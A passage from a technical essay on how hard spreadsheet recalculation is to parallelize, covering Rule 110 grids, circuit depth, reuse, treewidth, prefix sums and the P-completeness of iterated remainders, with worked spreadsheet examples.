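A much simpler grid is also enough. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a rule that updates every bit in a row at once from its own value and its neighbours. Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that a 0 becomes 1 if the bit to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. In cell B2, the rule is `=B1+C1-B1*C1-A1*B1*C1`. The first three terms compute B1 OR C1, and the last subtracts 1 if all three cells are 1.

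| A1 | B1 | C1 | B1+C1 | B1\*C1 | A1\*B1\*C1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight results match the definition in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011). The last column, read from top to bottom, is 01101110, the binary form of 110, which gives the rule its name.

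To run Rule 110, a user types bits into row 1 and fills the formula across and down from B2. A single 1 surrounded by 0s grows to the left, becoming 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proved that predicting t steps of the rule is P-complete. Cook had already shown that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine. His proof relied on tag systems, which repeatedly read the first symbol of a string, delete symbols from the front and add others at the end. The known way of simulating a Turing machine with a tag system was exponentially slow because it wrote the tape's contents in unary, using 1,000 symbols for the number 1,000. A reduction can't use such a simulation, because the grid would need exponentially many rows.

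Neary and Woods found a simulation that takes only polynomial time. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) reports that simulating t steps takes about t³ log t steps of Rule 110, and mentions a then unpublished improvement to t² log t. Even with the improvement, and ignoring constant factors, simulating 1,000 steps takes about ten million rows, roughly ten times as many as an Excel sheet has. The theorem describes how evaluation scales and isn't a practical way to run programs in a spreadsheet.

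The size of the problem in the theorem grows in proportion to t, as does the size of a workbook with one row per step. The top row can also be finite, as it must be in a workbook. Cook's construction fills an infinite row with repeating patterns on both sides, but *Small weakly universal Turing machines* notes that prediction remains P-complete for bounded starting rows. A cell t rows below the top depends on at most 2t + 1 cells in the top row anyway.

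One short formula, copied into every computed cell, is therefore enough to make evaluation P-complete. Earlier proofs for grids of this kind needed cells with six possible values, and later four, but Rule 110 needs only two.

Some copied formulas produce grids that are easy to predict. If A2 contains =1-A1\*B1 and a user fills it across and down, A3 is 1 exactly when B1 is 1 and at least one of its neighbours, A1 and C1, is also 1. Every isolated 1 has disappeared by row 3, and from then on each row repeats the row two above it, shifted one column to the left. Row 1,001 is therefore a shifted copy of row 3 and can be found without calculating the rows between them. Greenlaw and colleagues suggested that a similar grid of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, might be P-complete. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the argument above shows that such a grid is easy to predict, at least when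 all the inputs are in the top row.

### Monotone and planar circuits

Leslie Goldschlager proved that two restricted versions of the circuit value problem are also P-complete, as Greenlaw and colleagues recount. The first allows only monotone circuits, which contain AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. His proof replaces each gate with two, one for the gate's value and one for the opposite value. To compute an AND, the first gate takes the AND of the two input values and the second takes the OR of their opposites. For an OR, these two operations are switched, and a NOT swaps the two values in the pair. The translation supplies each input together with its opposite, so the new circuit needs no NOT gates. A workbook that uses only AND and OR can therefore be as hard to evaluate as any other.

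The second version allows only planar circuits, which can be drawn without any wires crossing. The proof replaces each crossing of wires carrying a and b with three XOR gates. The first computes x = a XOR b, and the other two compute a XOR x, which is b, and b XOR x, which is a. The two values therefore swap sides without their wires crossing. Each XOR gate can itself be built as a planar circuit. A workbook is therefore not easier to evaluate in parallel just because its references never cross.

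If a circuit is both monotone and planar, however, evaluation is in NC. Goldschlager's constructions don't cover this case, because the planar one needs negation to swap two wires, and the monotone one introduces new crossings when it pairs each value with its opposite.

### What unfolding costs

Unfolding a workbook turns it into a tree, which can be evaluated quickly in parallel, but the tree can be far larger than the workbook. Suppose A1 contains 1, A2 contains =A1+A1, A3 contains =A2+A2, and so on down to A41. The value of A41 is 2⁴⁰, or 1,099,511,627,776, so its unfolded formula is 1+1+1+… with about 1.1 trillion terms. Balancing makes a formula's depth proportional to the logarithm of its length, but the base-2 logarithm of 2⁴⁰ is 40, which is the depth of the original chain.

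A workbook can unfold into an exponentially large expression and still be easy to evaluate in parallel. In this chain every cell doubles the one above, so processors can combine the doublings in pairs, as in a running total, and reach 2⁴⁰ in six rounds. The Rule 110 grid unfolds into an even larger expression. Its formula contains seven references to the row above, so a cell in row 21 unfolds into 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, references to row 1, although only 41 cells there can affect it. For Rule 110, the P-completeness theorem rules out a general shortcut unless P equals NC.

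Storing results makes the same difference to the number of steps a spreadsheet engine performs. An engine that stores each result computes A41 with 40 additions. An engine that stores nothing evaluates A40 twice, A39 four times, and so on, for a total of about 2.2 trillion cell evaluations. At a billion evaluations a second, that takes about 37 minutes, and ten more cells would raise it to 26 days.

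In *Computational Models of Spreadsheet-Development*, Hodnigg, Clermont and Mittermeir (2008) explain that the open-source program Gnumeric calculates a cell by going through its expression and recursively recalculating every cell the expression refers to. They call this string reduction, which amounts to unfolding, and note that it is inefficient when the same cells come up more than once. Gnumeric therefore puts the cells in an evaluation queue, which brings it closer to graph reduction, in which the program computes a shared part once and reuses the result.

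Recursion does not repeat work as long as the engine keeps the results. *A Spreadsheet Core Implementation in C#* (Sestoft, 2006) describes CoreCalc, an engine built for experiments. CoreCalc also starts with any cell and works back to the cells it depends on, but it marks each formula as up to date once it has a value, and so evaluates each formula exactly once per recalculation. Keeping values from earlier recalculations can save further work. According to GRID's *Recalculation algorithm*, the company's engine recalculates a cell only if a changed value reaches it, except for cells that depend on volatile functions. If B1 contains =MIN(A1,10) and A1 changes from 20 to 30, B1 stays at 10, so the engine can skip the cells that depend only on B1.

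### Keeping some of the values

An engine can also keep some results and recompute others. Theorists study this tradeoff with a pebble game, in which a pebble on a cell means its value is in memory. A player can remove a pebble at any time, but can place one on a computed cell only if all the cells it refers to have pebbles. The most pebbles in use at once measures memory, and the number of placements measures time.

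Greenlaw and colleagues reported in 1995 that some graphs with n nodes need about n/log n pebbles, or 50,000 for a million nodes if constant factors are ignored. Using so few pebbles can take exponentially many moves. At the time, essentially all known methods for evaluating circuits followed the rules of this game or a variant of it.

Circuits can be evaluated in much less memory. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, extended his square-root bound on memory to circuits, showing that a circuit of size s needs at most about √s times a power of log s. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, reduced this to a constant multiple of √(s log s). For a million gates, that is about 4,500 bits, again ignoring constants.

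Shalunov's method groups the gates before unfolding the circuit. It divides an ordered list of the gates into blocks and treats each block as one large cell, whose value is the list of its gates' values. A block might refer to many earlier blocks, so the method adds "cables", chains of copying gates that carry values forward so that each block refers to at most two others. Unfolding the blocks gives a tree that is exponentially larger than the circuit but not very tall. The method computes parts of this tree as needed and never writes down the whole tree.

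Ordinary recursion would save no memory from this, because it would keep a block's worth of values at every level of the tree, and the height times the block size is about s. Cook and Mertz's tree evaluation method needs memory closer to the sum of the height and the block size, apart from a logarithmic factor. It avoids the limits of the pebble game because the same memory can hold a mixture of several values at once. The method takes more time, however, since it still has to work through the exponentially large tree.

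### What P-completeness implies

Because circuit evaluation is P-complete, no method in NC can evaluate every workbook unless NC equals P. Umans points out that logarithmic memory is enough to evaluate every circuit only if L equals P.

Although evaluation is P-complete, one processor can still recalculate a workbook in time proportional to its size, and parallel processors can still speed it up. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) points out that simulating t steps of a one-dimensional automaton takes about t² steps on a serial computer but only about t on a parallel one. A cell 1,000 rows down in the Rule 110 grid depends on about a million cells, and enough processors can calculate them in 1,000 rounds, one row at a time.

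The theorem also describes how difficulty grows across all workbooks, not how hard any particular one is. For circuits in general, the known speedups are small. Greenlaw and colleagues cite Paterson and Valiant's theorem that any circuit of T gates has an equivalent circuit with depth proportional to T/log T. Ignoring constants, a circuit of a million gates would have an equivalent with about 50,000 layers, but the new circuit may need exponentially many gates.

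Even a method in NC may not be faster in practice. Greenlaw and colleagues compare a parallel method that takes √n steps with one that takes (log n)⁴, and calculate that the first is faster until n reaches about 10¹³. Calculating the million cells of the Rule 110 grid row by row takes 1,000 rounds, whereas a method that took (log n)⁴ steps would need about 160,000.

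## How much depth does it take for reuse to matter?

The circuits in the proof that circuit evaluation is P-complete are deep and reuse results in every layer. A workbook with only one of these properties is easier to evaluate. If it never reuses a result, it is a tree, and balancing turns any tree into an equivalent with logarithmic depth. A shallow workbook that does reuse results can be unfolded into a tree with a manageable number of copies, because the copies multiply over only a few layers.

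### Shallow workbooks

Barrington and Maciel (2000) point out in *Lecture 5* that unfolding a circuit into a tree doesn't change its depth. A tree of two-input gates with depth d has at most 2^d leaves, however often the original circuit reused its gates. Logarithmic depth therefore implies polynomial size, so the definition of NC1 doesn't need to mention size.

In a workbook of a million two-operand cells with depth 20, each result unfolds into a formula with at most about a million leaves. At depth 40 the limit is about a trillion, which is too many to write out but only the square of the number of cells. At depth 400, which is about (log₂ n)² for n cells, the limit is about 10¹²⁰, and unfolding no longer gives a useful bound.

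These bounds apply when the network is fixed and only its inputs vary. An evaluator that accepts any workbook must also follow the addresses in the cells. For a workbook of logarithmic depth, the complexity class is then L, as it is for trees. Gál and Jang (2013) note in *A Generalization of Spira's Theorem and Circuits with Small Segregators or Separators* that memory proportional to a circuit's depth is enough to evaluate it.

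### Which references count as reuse?

Suppose 10,000 invoice rows refer to an exchange rate typed into H1. H1 has a fan-out of 10,000, but the workbook is still tree-like because the number could replace the reference in every row, just as Buss and colleagues substitute values for a formula's variables.

If H1 instead contains =1/H2, the workbook reuses a computed cell. Unfolding then repeats one division 10,000 times, which adds one operation to each row. If two cells read a subtotal of 10,000 rows, unfolding makes one extra copy of the whole subtotal. Both workbooks stay small, even though one fan-out is 5,000 times the other.

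The number of leaves in the unfolded workbook is a better measure than fan-out. One pass through the cells is enough to find it. An input cell counts as one leaf, and a computed cell's count is the sum of the counts for all its references. If the number is polynomial, unfolding and then balancing puts evaluation in NC1, whatever the depth.

In a spreadsheet bank statement with 1,000 payments, each row adds its payment to the balance above, a second column flags each negative balance with a 1, and a cell at the bottom adds up the flags. Every balance except the last is used in two cells, the next balance and its own flag. Still, the balance in row i expands to a formula with only i leaves, so the formula for the total has 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 leaves.

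A loan schedule behaves very differently. Each month has an opening balance, interest equal to that balance times a rate, and a closing balance equal to the opening balance plus interest minus a payment. Again two cells use a computed value, in this case the opening balance, but here both uses feed into the closing balance, which becomes the next month's opening balance. The unfolded formula therefore more than doubles in size every month. After 360 months it contains 2³⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸, copies of the original loan.

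Like the chain of doublings, the schedule is nevertheless easy to evaluate in parallel. If the rate is r, the closing balance is (1 + r) times the opening balance, minus the payment. Each month therefore has the form BX + C, where X is the opening balance, and joining months in pairs covers all 360 in nine rounds. A small number of leaves is enough to show that a workbook is easy to evaluate in parallel, but workbooks with many leaves can also be easy.

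### Ranges and constant depth

A cell containing =SUM(D2:D10001) has 10,000 operands but adds only one layer to a workbook's depth. Cells with two operands each would need 14 layers to compute the same sum. A workbook that uses functions over ranges can therefore stay at the same depth while its results depend on more and more inputs.

AND and OR over a range are single gates in an AC0 circuit. SUM needs TC0, which can count. To add 1,000 numbers, a TC0 circuit first counts the 1s in each binary column. Each count is at most 1,000, so it fits in ten bits. The circuit can then rearrange the counts as ten numbers with the same sum and add those in a constant number of further layers. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding shifted copies of one of them. Comparing two numbers takes only AC0, because the first bit in which they differ decides the result.

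If computing each cell takes at most c layers, a workbook of depth 3 takes at most 3c layers, however many rows it has. A constant-depth workbook built from addition, multiplication and comparison is therefore in TC0, with or without reuse. No smaller class covers all such workbooks. The formula =IF(SUM(A1:A1001)>500,1,0) is a majority gate, so any TC0 circuit can be written as a constant-depth workbook.

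Division and the product of a whole range are also in TC0, but this took much longer to prove. Allender's *The Division Breakthroughs* explains the method, which represents a number by its remainders after division by many small primes. With the prime 7, some power of 3 leaves each nonzero remainder. For example, 3⁵ leaves 5, 3⁴ leaves 4 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 5, 4 and 6, the circuit adds the exponents to get 12, and 3¹² leaves remainder 1, as does the product, 120. This turns a long product into a long sum, which a TC0 circuit can compute.

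The obstacle was turning the remainders back into ordinary digits. Researchers found constant-depth circuits for this in the 1980s, but the known procedure for constructing them needed polynomial time. Andrew Chiu's 1995 master's thesis showed that logarithmic memory is enough for division. The result went largely unnoticed for years because he left for law school. In 2001 Bill Hesse, then a student, gave TC0 circuits for division that are as simple to describe as theorists usually require. He published the full proof with Allender and Barrington.

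Ranges also lower the depth at which reuse can matter. Suppose a second workbook computes which of 1,000 cells depend on which others. It starts with a table of direct references, with one entry for each of the million pairs. In each round, it records that cell v depends on cell u if the previous table shows that v depends on some cell w and w depends on u. Each round doubles the length of the paths covered, so ten rounds are enough. With AND and OR over ranges, each round takes two layers, for a total depth of 20. But each entry refers to about 2,000 entries in the previous table, so writing out one final entry without reuse would take about 10³³ leaves.

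With two-operand cells, the same rounds take about 11 layers each, or 110 in total, roughly (log₂ n)². Jansen and Sarma (2009), in *Balancing Bounded Treewidth Circuits*, recall that this path-finding problem is complete for NL, the guessing version of L. Nobody has found an NC1 method for any NL-complete problem. A workbook of logarithmic depth that both reuses results and applies functions to ranges can therefore solve a problem that has no known NC1 method.

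### From powers of the logarithm to P

A workbook whose depth grows as (log n)² or (log n)³ may be impossible to unfold, but processors can still evaluate it one layer at a time, and the number of layers is small enough for NC. Reuse can move such a workbook out of NC1, but can't make it P-complete unless NC equals P.

Depth proportional to a fixed power of n is enough for P-completeness. A Rule 110 grid with t rows and about t columns has about t² cells, so its depth is only the square root of its size. Smaller powers are also enough, because adding unused input cells until the depth is the tenth root of the number of cells makes the workbook larger but no easier to evaluate.

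Balancing removes excess depth from trees, by Spira's theorem. *The Size and Depth of Layered Boolean Circuits* points out that a version of this theorem for all circuits would imply that P equals NC1. Balancing does work for circuits of some special shapes.

### Narrow workbooks

The simplest such shape is narrow. Suppose each row contains three computed TRUE/FALSE cells that refer only to the row above and to their own row's inputs. The three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so each row acts as a table that maps the combination in the row above to its own. Processors can combine these tables in pairs, as with the chain of single bits. This works even if every row reuses values, because the three cells may refer to those in the row above in any pattern.

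For Boolean circuits of any fixed width, evaluation is in NC1. Conversely, a single column whose cells each hold a number from 1 to 5 can solve any problem in NC1. This is Barrington's theorem, which Barrington and Maciel prove in their lecture. For example, such a column can compute A AND B in four rows. The column starts at 1, and a row whose input is 0 copies the number above. If its input is 1, row 1 follows the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and row 2 follows 1→3→5→4→2→1. Rows 3 and 4 follow the same two cycles backwards.

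| Row | Input it reads | A=1, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=0, B=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either input is 0, the other input's two steps cancel and the column returns to 1. If both are 1, it ends at 3. Replacing each input with a smaller program of the same kind gives longer formulas, and a formula of depth d takes at most 4^d rows. Depth 10 needs up to 1,048,576 rows, the maximum in an Excel sheet. At most one other cell refers to each computed cell in the column, so only the inputs are reused.

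Treewidth extends the idea from narrow columns to narrow branching shapes. A tree decomposition sorts the cells into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. If one cell refers to another, the two must share a bag, and the bags containing any one cell must be connected in the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width possible. A tree has treewidth 1. The five-cell workbook has treewidth 2, using the bags {A1, B1}, {B1, C1, C2} and {C1, C2, D1}. A workbook whose rows have k cells and refer only to the row above has treewidth at most 2k − 1, because each pair of neighbouring rows can form a bag.

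Jansen and Sarma proved that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of bounded treewidth solve exactly the problems in NC1, provided the circuits need not be constructible by a simple procedure. For a circuit with n gates and treewidth k, their equivalent circuit has depth proportional to k² log n. Gál and Jang reduced this to k log n. With k = 10 and a million gates, this reduces the depth from 2,000 layers to 200, ignoring constant factors.

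Gál and Jang's proof uses a segregator, a set of gates whose removal leaves every other gate depending on at most two thirds of the circuit. If the segregator has p gates, processors evaluate the rest of the circuit for all 2^p combinations of those gates' values. At the same time, they compute the gates' actual values, which they then use to select the right version. With p = 1, this is the cut that Spira used for formulas.

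A few heavily used cells raise the width only slightly. If 10,000 rows refer to one computed exchange rate, adding that cell to every bag raises the width by at most one. Shared constants do not raise it, since Jansen and Sarma give each cell that uses a constant its own copy.

Ten carried bits have only 1,024 combinations to try, but one 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, which is too many to try even though the width is constant. Carried numbers can be handled only with a short description of how the output depends on the input, such as the loan schedule's BX + C, and some narrow workbooks have none. In a column where each cell squares the one above, 40 squarings raise the input to the power 2⁴⁰. Jansen and Sarma note that a circuit of additions and multiplications with logarithmic depth can reach only polynomial powers. Their theorem for arithmetic circuits therefore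 requires that the two factors of a multiplication never depend on the same gate.

The bound also weakens as the cuts get larger. Planar circuits have segregators of size about √n, so a planar circuit of a million gates has an equivalent circuit with about 1,000 layers, again ignoring constants. A Rule 110 grid of the same size already has about 1,000 rows, so the bound gives no improvement there.

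### From one workbook to a family

One objection is that a single workbook has a fixed number of cells, so its depth is constant and a large enough table could list its result for every possible input. Complexity classes apply to families of circuits, and *Arithmetic Circuits* (Barrington, 2012) treats the size and depth of such families as functions of the input size.

Spreadsheet users create such families whenever they add rows and fill the formulas down. Because the fill pattern and the number of rows determine the whole workbook, filling down provides the simple construction procedure that the definition of a family requires. Suppose an invoice sheet has quantities in column A, prices in column B and a tax multiplier typed into H1, with the first invoice in row 2. E2 contains =D2, and the other formulas follow the pattern shown for row 3.

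| Column | Formula in row 3 | Depth with 100 invoices | Depth with 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | =A3\*B3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | =C3\*$H$1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | =E2+D3 | 102 | 10,002 |
| F | =SUM(D$2:D3) | 3 | 3 |

Columns C and D use only their own row and an input, so their depth stays constant. Column E refers to the row above, so its depth grows with the number of rows. Column F computes the same running totals as E at constant depth, but for 10,000 invoices it makes about 50 million references, compared with 20,000 for E. Since F is in TC0, the problem E solves is too, and E's depth is only an upper limit on that problem's difficulty.

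The effect of growth on depth also depends on the direction in which a workbook grows. In a budget with one row per product and one column per month, where each month refers to the previous one, adding months increases the depth but adding products does not. Measuring depth at a single workbook size cannot show how it grows. A depth of 12 in a workbook of 4,096 cells is log₂ n, but it is also about n^0.3, and it could be a constant.

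If a fill refers to the row above, its depth grows with the number of rows, and its complexity then depends on the number of columns. With a fixed number of columns and values of fixed length, the family has bounded width, which in theory puts it in NC1. If the number of columns grows with the number of rows, evaluation can be P-complete, as it is for the Rule 110 grid. Gál and Jang note that evaluation remains P-complete for layered circuits, in which every wire runs between neighbouring layers, so a row-by-row layout does not rule out P-completeness.

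They also show that memory proportional to √n is enough for layered circuits. In a workbook of a million cells, at most 1,000 rows can have 1,000 cells or more. An evaluator can store the values of a narrower row. To get past a run of wide rows, it computes each value it needs in the next narrow row recursively from the stored ones, so the recursion is at most about 1,000 rows deep.

The table below gives the class for each combination of depth and reuse, where n is the number of cells and every cell holds 0 or 1. In the last column, formulas can use AND, OR and counts over ranges.

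| Growth of depth | Two operands, no reuse | Two operands, reuse | Ranges, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | AC0 | TC0 |
| log n | NC1 | NC1 | NC, with depth (log n)² |
| (log n)^k, for k of 2 or more | NC1 | NC, with depth (log n)^k | NC, with depth (log n)^(k+1) |
| A power of n, such as √n | NC1 | Up to P-complete | Up to P-complete |
| Any, with bounded width or treewidth | NC1 | NC1 | Not covered by these theorems |

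The NC1 entries become L (logarithmic space) if the evaluator must accept any workbook of the given kind, with its contents spread over cells in arbitrary order. For bounded treewidth, this holds because, as Krebs and colleagues note, logarithmic memory is enough to find a suitable tree decomposition.

To place a real workbook in the table, one would measure:

- its depth at two or more sizes, after deciding whether it grows by rows, columns or sheets;
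- the fan-out of its computed cells, separately from that of its input cells;
- the number of leaves in each final result when unfolded, stored as a logarithm because it may be enormous;
- the number of computed values that each row passes on to later rows, and whether it grows with the workbook;
- the length of the longest range in any spreadsheet formula, and whether it grows too.

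## How do the functions inside the cells change the answer?

Two workbooks with the same dependency graph, and therefore the same depth, reuse and width, can differ greatly in how hard they are to evaluate. Replacing the Rule 110 formula in B2 and all its copies with =MOD(A1+B1+C1,2) leaves the graph unchanged. But the value of a cell 1,024 rows below the top row then depends on only three cells in that row, and it can be calculated without the rows between. The functions can also make a simple graph hard to evaluate, and even a single column that never reuses a result can be P-complete.

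### Running totals and loan balances

A column of running totals, which mathematicians call prefix sums, doesn't have to be calculated from top to bottom. Harris, Sengupta and Owens, in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*, cite Guy Blelloch's description of it as a computation that seems inherently sequential but has an efficient parallel algorithm.

Adding in pairs gives the last total quickly, and a small change to the method gives every running total. In the version described in San Diego State University's *Scan* (1996), every cell first adds the value one place above it, then the value two places above, then four, and so on. Payments of 5, 3, 8 and 2 become 5, 8, 11 and 10 after the first round, and the running totals 5, 8, 16 and 18 after the second. For 1,024 payments, this takes ten rounds and 9,217 additions, about nine times as many additions as one processor needs.

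The same method works for loan balances. Suppose B1 holds 1,000, the monthly rate is 1% and the payment is 100, so B2 contains =B1+B1\*0.01-100. The next three balances are 910, 819.10 and 727.291. Each formula uses the previous balance x twice, but it simplifies to 1.01x − 100. Two rows together give 1.0201x − 201, and three give 1.030301x − 303.01. For x = 1,000, three rows give 1,030.301 − 303.01 = 727.291, as before. The method still works if the rate and the payment differ from row to row, as long as they don't depend on the balance.

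Several columns can also pass values to one another. A recurrent neural network has this structure, because it reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a short list of numbers at each step. In a linear update, each new number is a sum of multiples of the old ones plus a constant, and the row's own inputs determine the multiples and the constant. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a circuit with depth proportional to log n times log\* n can evaluate networks with linear updates, however long the exact numbers become. Log\* n is the number of times the logarithm must be taken to get from n down to 1, which is at most 5 for any workbook that could exist.

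This linear case reaches its full difficulty with only three columns. Suppose each row adds, subtracts or ignores the three values above it, depending on its inputs. Then deciding whether the final value is positive is complete for the class that Merrill and colleagues use, which lies between NC1 and L.

In all these examples, processors combine the rows by multiplying a long list of objects, such as numbers or matrices. *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication*, by Immerman and Landau, shows that the difficulty depends on the objects, and that different choices give complete problems for most of the natural low-level complexity classes.

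### Circuits of exclusive-or gates

The formula =MOD(A1+B1+C1,2) computes the exclusive-or of three cells, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. *Sparse Hard Sets for P Yield Space-Efficient Algorithms* (Ogihara, 1996) proves that in a workbook made only of such formulas, a cell is 1 exactly when an odd number of paths lead to it from inputs that hold 1.

In the grid, five top-row cells can reach a given cell two rows below, by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths respectively. The even counts cancel, which leaves the cell directly above and the cells two places to its left and right. The same happens whenever the number of rows is a power of two, so after 1,024 rows only the cell directly above and those 1,024 places to either side matter. For other numbers of rows, more cells can matter, but counting paths still identifies them.

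This turns evaluation into linear algebra. A table of 0s and 1s records which cells refer directly to which others. Multiplying the table by itself, and keeping only whether each entry is odd or even, shows whether the number of paths of length two between each pair of cells is odd or even. Each further squaring doubles the path length. Ogihara splits paths in half in this way to show that memory proportional to (log n)² is enough. The same splitting also gives a parallel method with about (log n)² layers.

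Goldschlager and Parberry determined which other sets of two-input gates make circuit evaluation easy. The problem remains P-complete unless the circuit uses only AND, only OR, or only gates from the exclusive-or family (exclusive-or, its negation and NOT). A circuit of OR gates, for example, outputs 1 exactly when a path leads from an input of 1 to the output.

### A chain of remainders

Suppose B1 holds a whole number, column A holds a list of others, and B2 contains =MOD(B1,A2), filled down. Each remainder goes only into the next formula, so the graph is a chain. *The iterated mod problem* (Karloff and Ruzzo, 1989) nevertheless proved that deciding whether the last remainder is 0 is P-complete if the numbers can be arbitrarily long.

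The proof encodes a circuit as one number, with a bit for each wire. Chatterjee (2024) gives the steps in *The Iterated Mod Problem*. The earlier four-gate circuit for exclusive-or is large enough to show them. Its inputs are p and q, and its NAND gates are C, D, E and F.

| Wires | Values they carry | Gate they enter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | p and q | C |
| 6 and 5 | p and C | D |
| 4 and 3 | q and C | E |
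| 2 and 1 | D and E | F |
| 0 | F | none (the output) |

B1 starts with the values of p and q in the bits for their wires and a 1 in all the remaining bits. Each gate is then evaluated by taking two remainders.

| Cell | Modulus in column A | p=0, q=0 | p=0, q=1 | p=1, q=0 | p=1, q=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | none | 47 | 191 | 367 | 511 |
| B2 (gate C) | 424 | 47 | 191 | 367 | 87 |
| B3 (gate C) | 128 | 47 | 63 | 111 | 87 |
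| B4 (gate D) | 100 | 47 | 63 | 11 | 87 |
| B5 (gate D) | 32 | 15 | 31 | 11 | 23 |
| B6 (gate E) | 26 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| B7 (gate E) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| B8 (gate F) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B9 (gate F) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The modulus 424 is 256 + 128 + 32 + 8, the bits for the two wires into gate C (8 and 7) and the two wires out of it (5 and 3). If p and q are both 1, all four bits are 1, so the number is at least 424 and taking the remainder subtracts 424 once. That sets wires 5 and 3 to 0, the correct NAND output. If p or q is 0, the number is less than 424 and doesn't change, so wires 5 and 3 stay at 1. The next modulus, 128, clears any 1s left on wires 8 and 7.

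Two gates use C's result, but each remainder in the chain is used only once, because the two uses of C are encoded as two bits of one modulus. A circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a chain of 2,000 remainders that starts with a number of about 600 digits. Processors can still split such a chain in the middle, but they would need a short description of how the lower half depends on a 600-digit number. If such descriptions always existed and were easy to combine, P would equal NC.

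The same problem for polynomials is in NC. Chatterjee explains that taking a remainder of whole numbers tests two bits at once, because dividing binary 10 by the larger binary 11 leaves 10 unchanged. But dividing x² by x² + x leaves −x. Polynomial division subtracts whenever the degree is high enough, whatever the other coefficients are, so the whole chain of remainders becomes a system of linear equations.

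Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor is also a column of remainders, each divided into the one before. Chatterjee describes its parallel complexity as poorly understood. Karloff and Ruzzo's theorem does not settle that complexity, because the algorithm computes its moduli instead of reading them from a list.

### IF, MIN and MAX

The remainder is hard because it contains a comparison, which IF makes visible. Suppose B2 contains =IF(B1>=A2,B1-A2,B1), filled down, which subtracts each amount in column A that is no larger than what is left. If B1 is 73 and column A lists 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 from A2 down, column B reads 73, 23, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, which shows how to pay 73 with at most one note or coin of each kind. Each amount in column A is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. Chatterjee recounts that for lists of this kind, deciding whether column B ends at 0 is P-complete,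 again for arbitrarily long numbers.

An IF column can be difficult to evaluate even if its numbers are short. Suppose each row lists an arrow from the point in column A to the point in column B, and C2 contains =IF(A2=C1,B2,C1), copied down. Column C then follows the arrows. If C1 is 1 and the arrows are 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the column becomes 3, 3, 4, 6. Merrill and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a path reaches a given point is L-complete, even if each point has at most one outgoing arrow and the rows are in order of starting point. The problem is therefore unlikely to be in NC1.

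Rows that each contain a single MAX can often still be combined into one short formula. In a stock sheet, B2 might contain =MAX(0,B1+A2), because stock cannot fall below zero. If the next two changes are −30 and +20, the two rows together turn a starting stock of x into MAX(20, x − 10). A starting stock of 25 falls to 0 and then rises to 20, and the combined formula also gives 20. Two numbers are enough to describe any stretch of this column. A loan balance that stops at zero needs three, because its rows combine into MAX(c, ax + b).

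With several columns, the difficulty of evaluation again depends on whether values are reused. Allender, Krebs and McKenzie (2017), in *Better Complexity Bounds for Cost Register Automata*, studied machines that read an input once and update a fixed number of stored values, much like a workbook with a fixed number of columns. If the machine uses each value at most once per step, evaluation is in NC1, both for MIN with addition and for addition with multiplication. If it can use values more than once per step, evaluation can be P-complete even with a small fixed number of values and only MIN and addition, or only MAX and addition.

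Their proof builds a comparison out of MAX and arithmetic. To subtract b from a only when b is no larger than a, they compute a + MAX(−b, −k × MAX(0, a − b + 1)), where k is a power of two larger than b. With b = 5 and k = 8, 13 becomes 13 + MAX(−5, −72) = 8, while 3 becomes 3 + MAX(−5, 0) = 3. Repeating this step with multiples of b computes a remainder, so the machine can run Karloff and Ruzzo's chain. They multiply by k by doubling repeatedly, and each doubling uses the same value twice. Finally, they rewrite the program to avoid subtraction.

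If a workbook has n rows and a fixed number of columns, and each row depends only on the row above and its own inputs, the difficulty of recalculating it depends on the formulas and on the length of the numbers.

| Length of the numbers passed down | Exact linear rows | Rows with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | NC1 | NC1 |
| Proportional to log n | Depth log n × log\* n | L, and sometimes L-complete |
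| Up to a power of n | Depth log n × log\* n | Up to P-complete |

### Rounding

Real loan schedules usually round every row to cents, as in =ROUND(B1\*1.01-100,2). The balances above become 910.00, 819.10 and 727.29. A rounded row no longer has the form ax + b, so the linear result of Merrill and colleagues does not apply to it.

Rounding can make a column P-complete if a formula also uses the unrounded value. For example, =B1-A2\*INT(B1/A2) is equivalent to MOD(B1,A2). That argument doesn't carry over directly to the loan schedule, because a larger number can have a smaller remainder, but a larger opening balance never leads to a smaller closing balance. The upper limits in the right-hand column of the table still apply, so the rounded schedule is in NC1 if balances have a fixed number of digits, and in L if the number of digits grows like log n.

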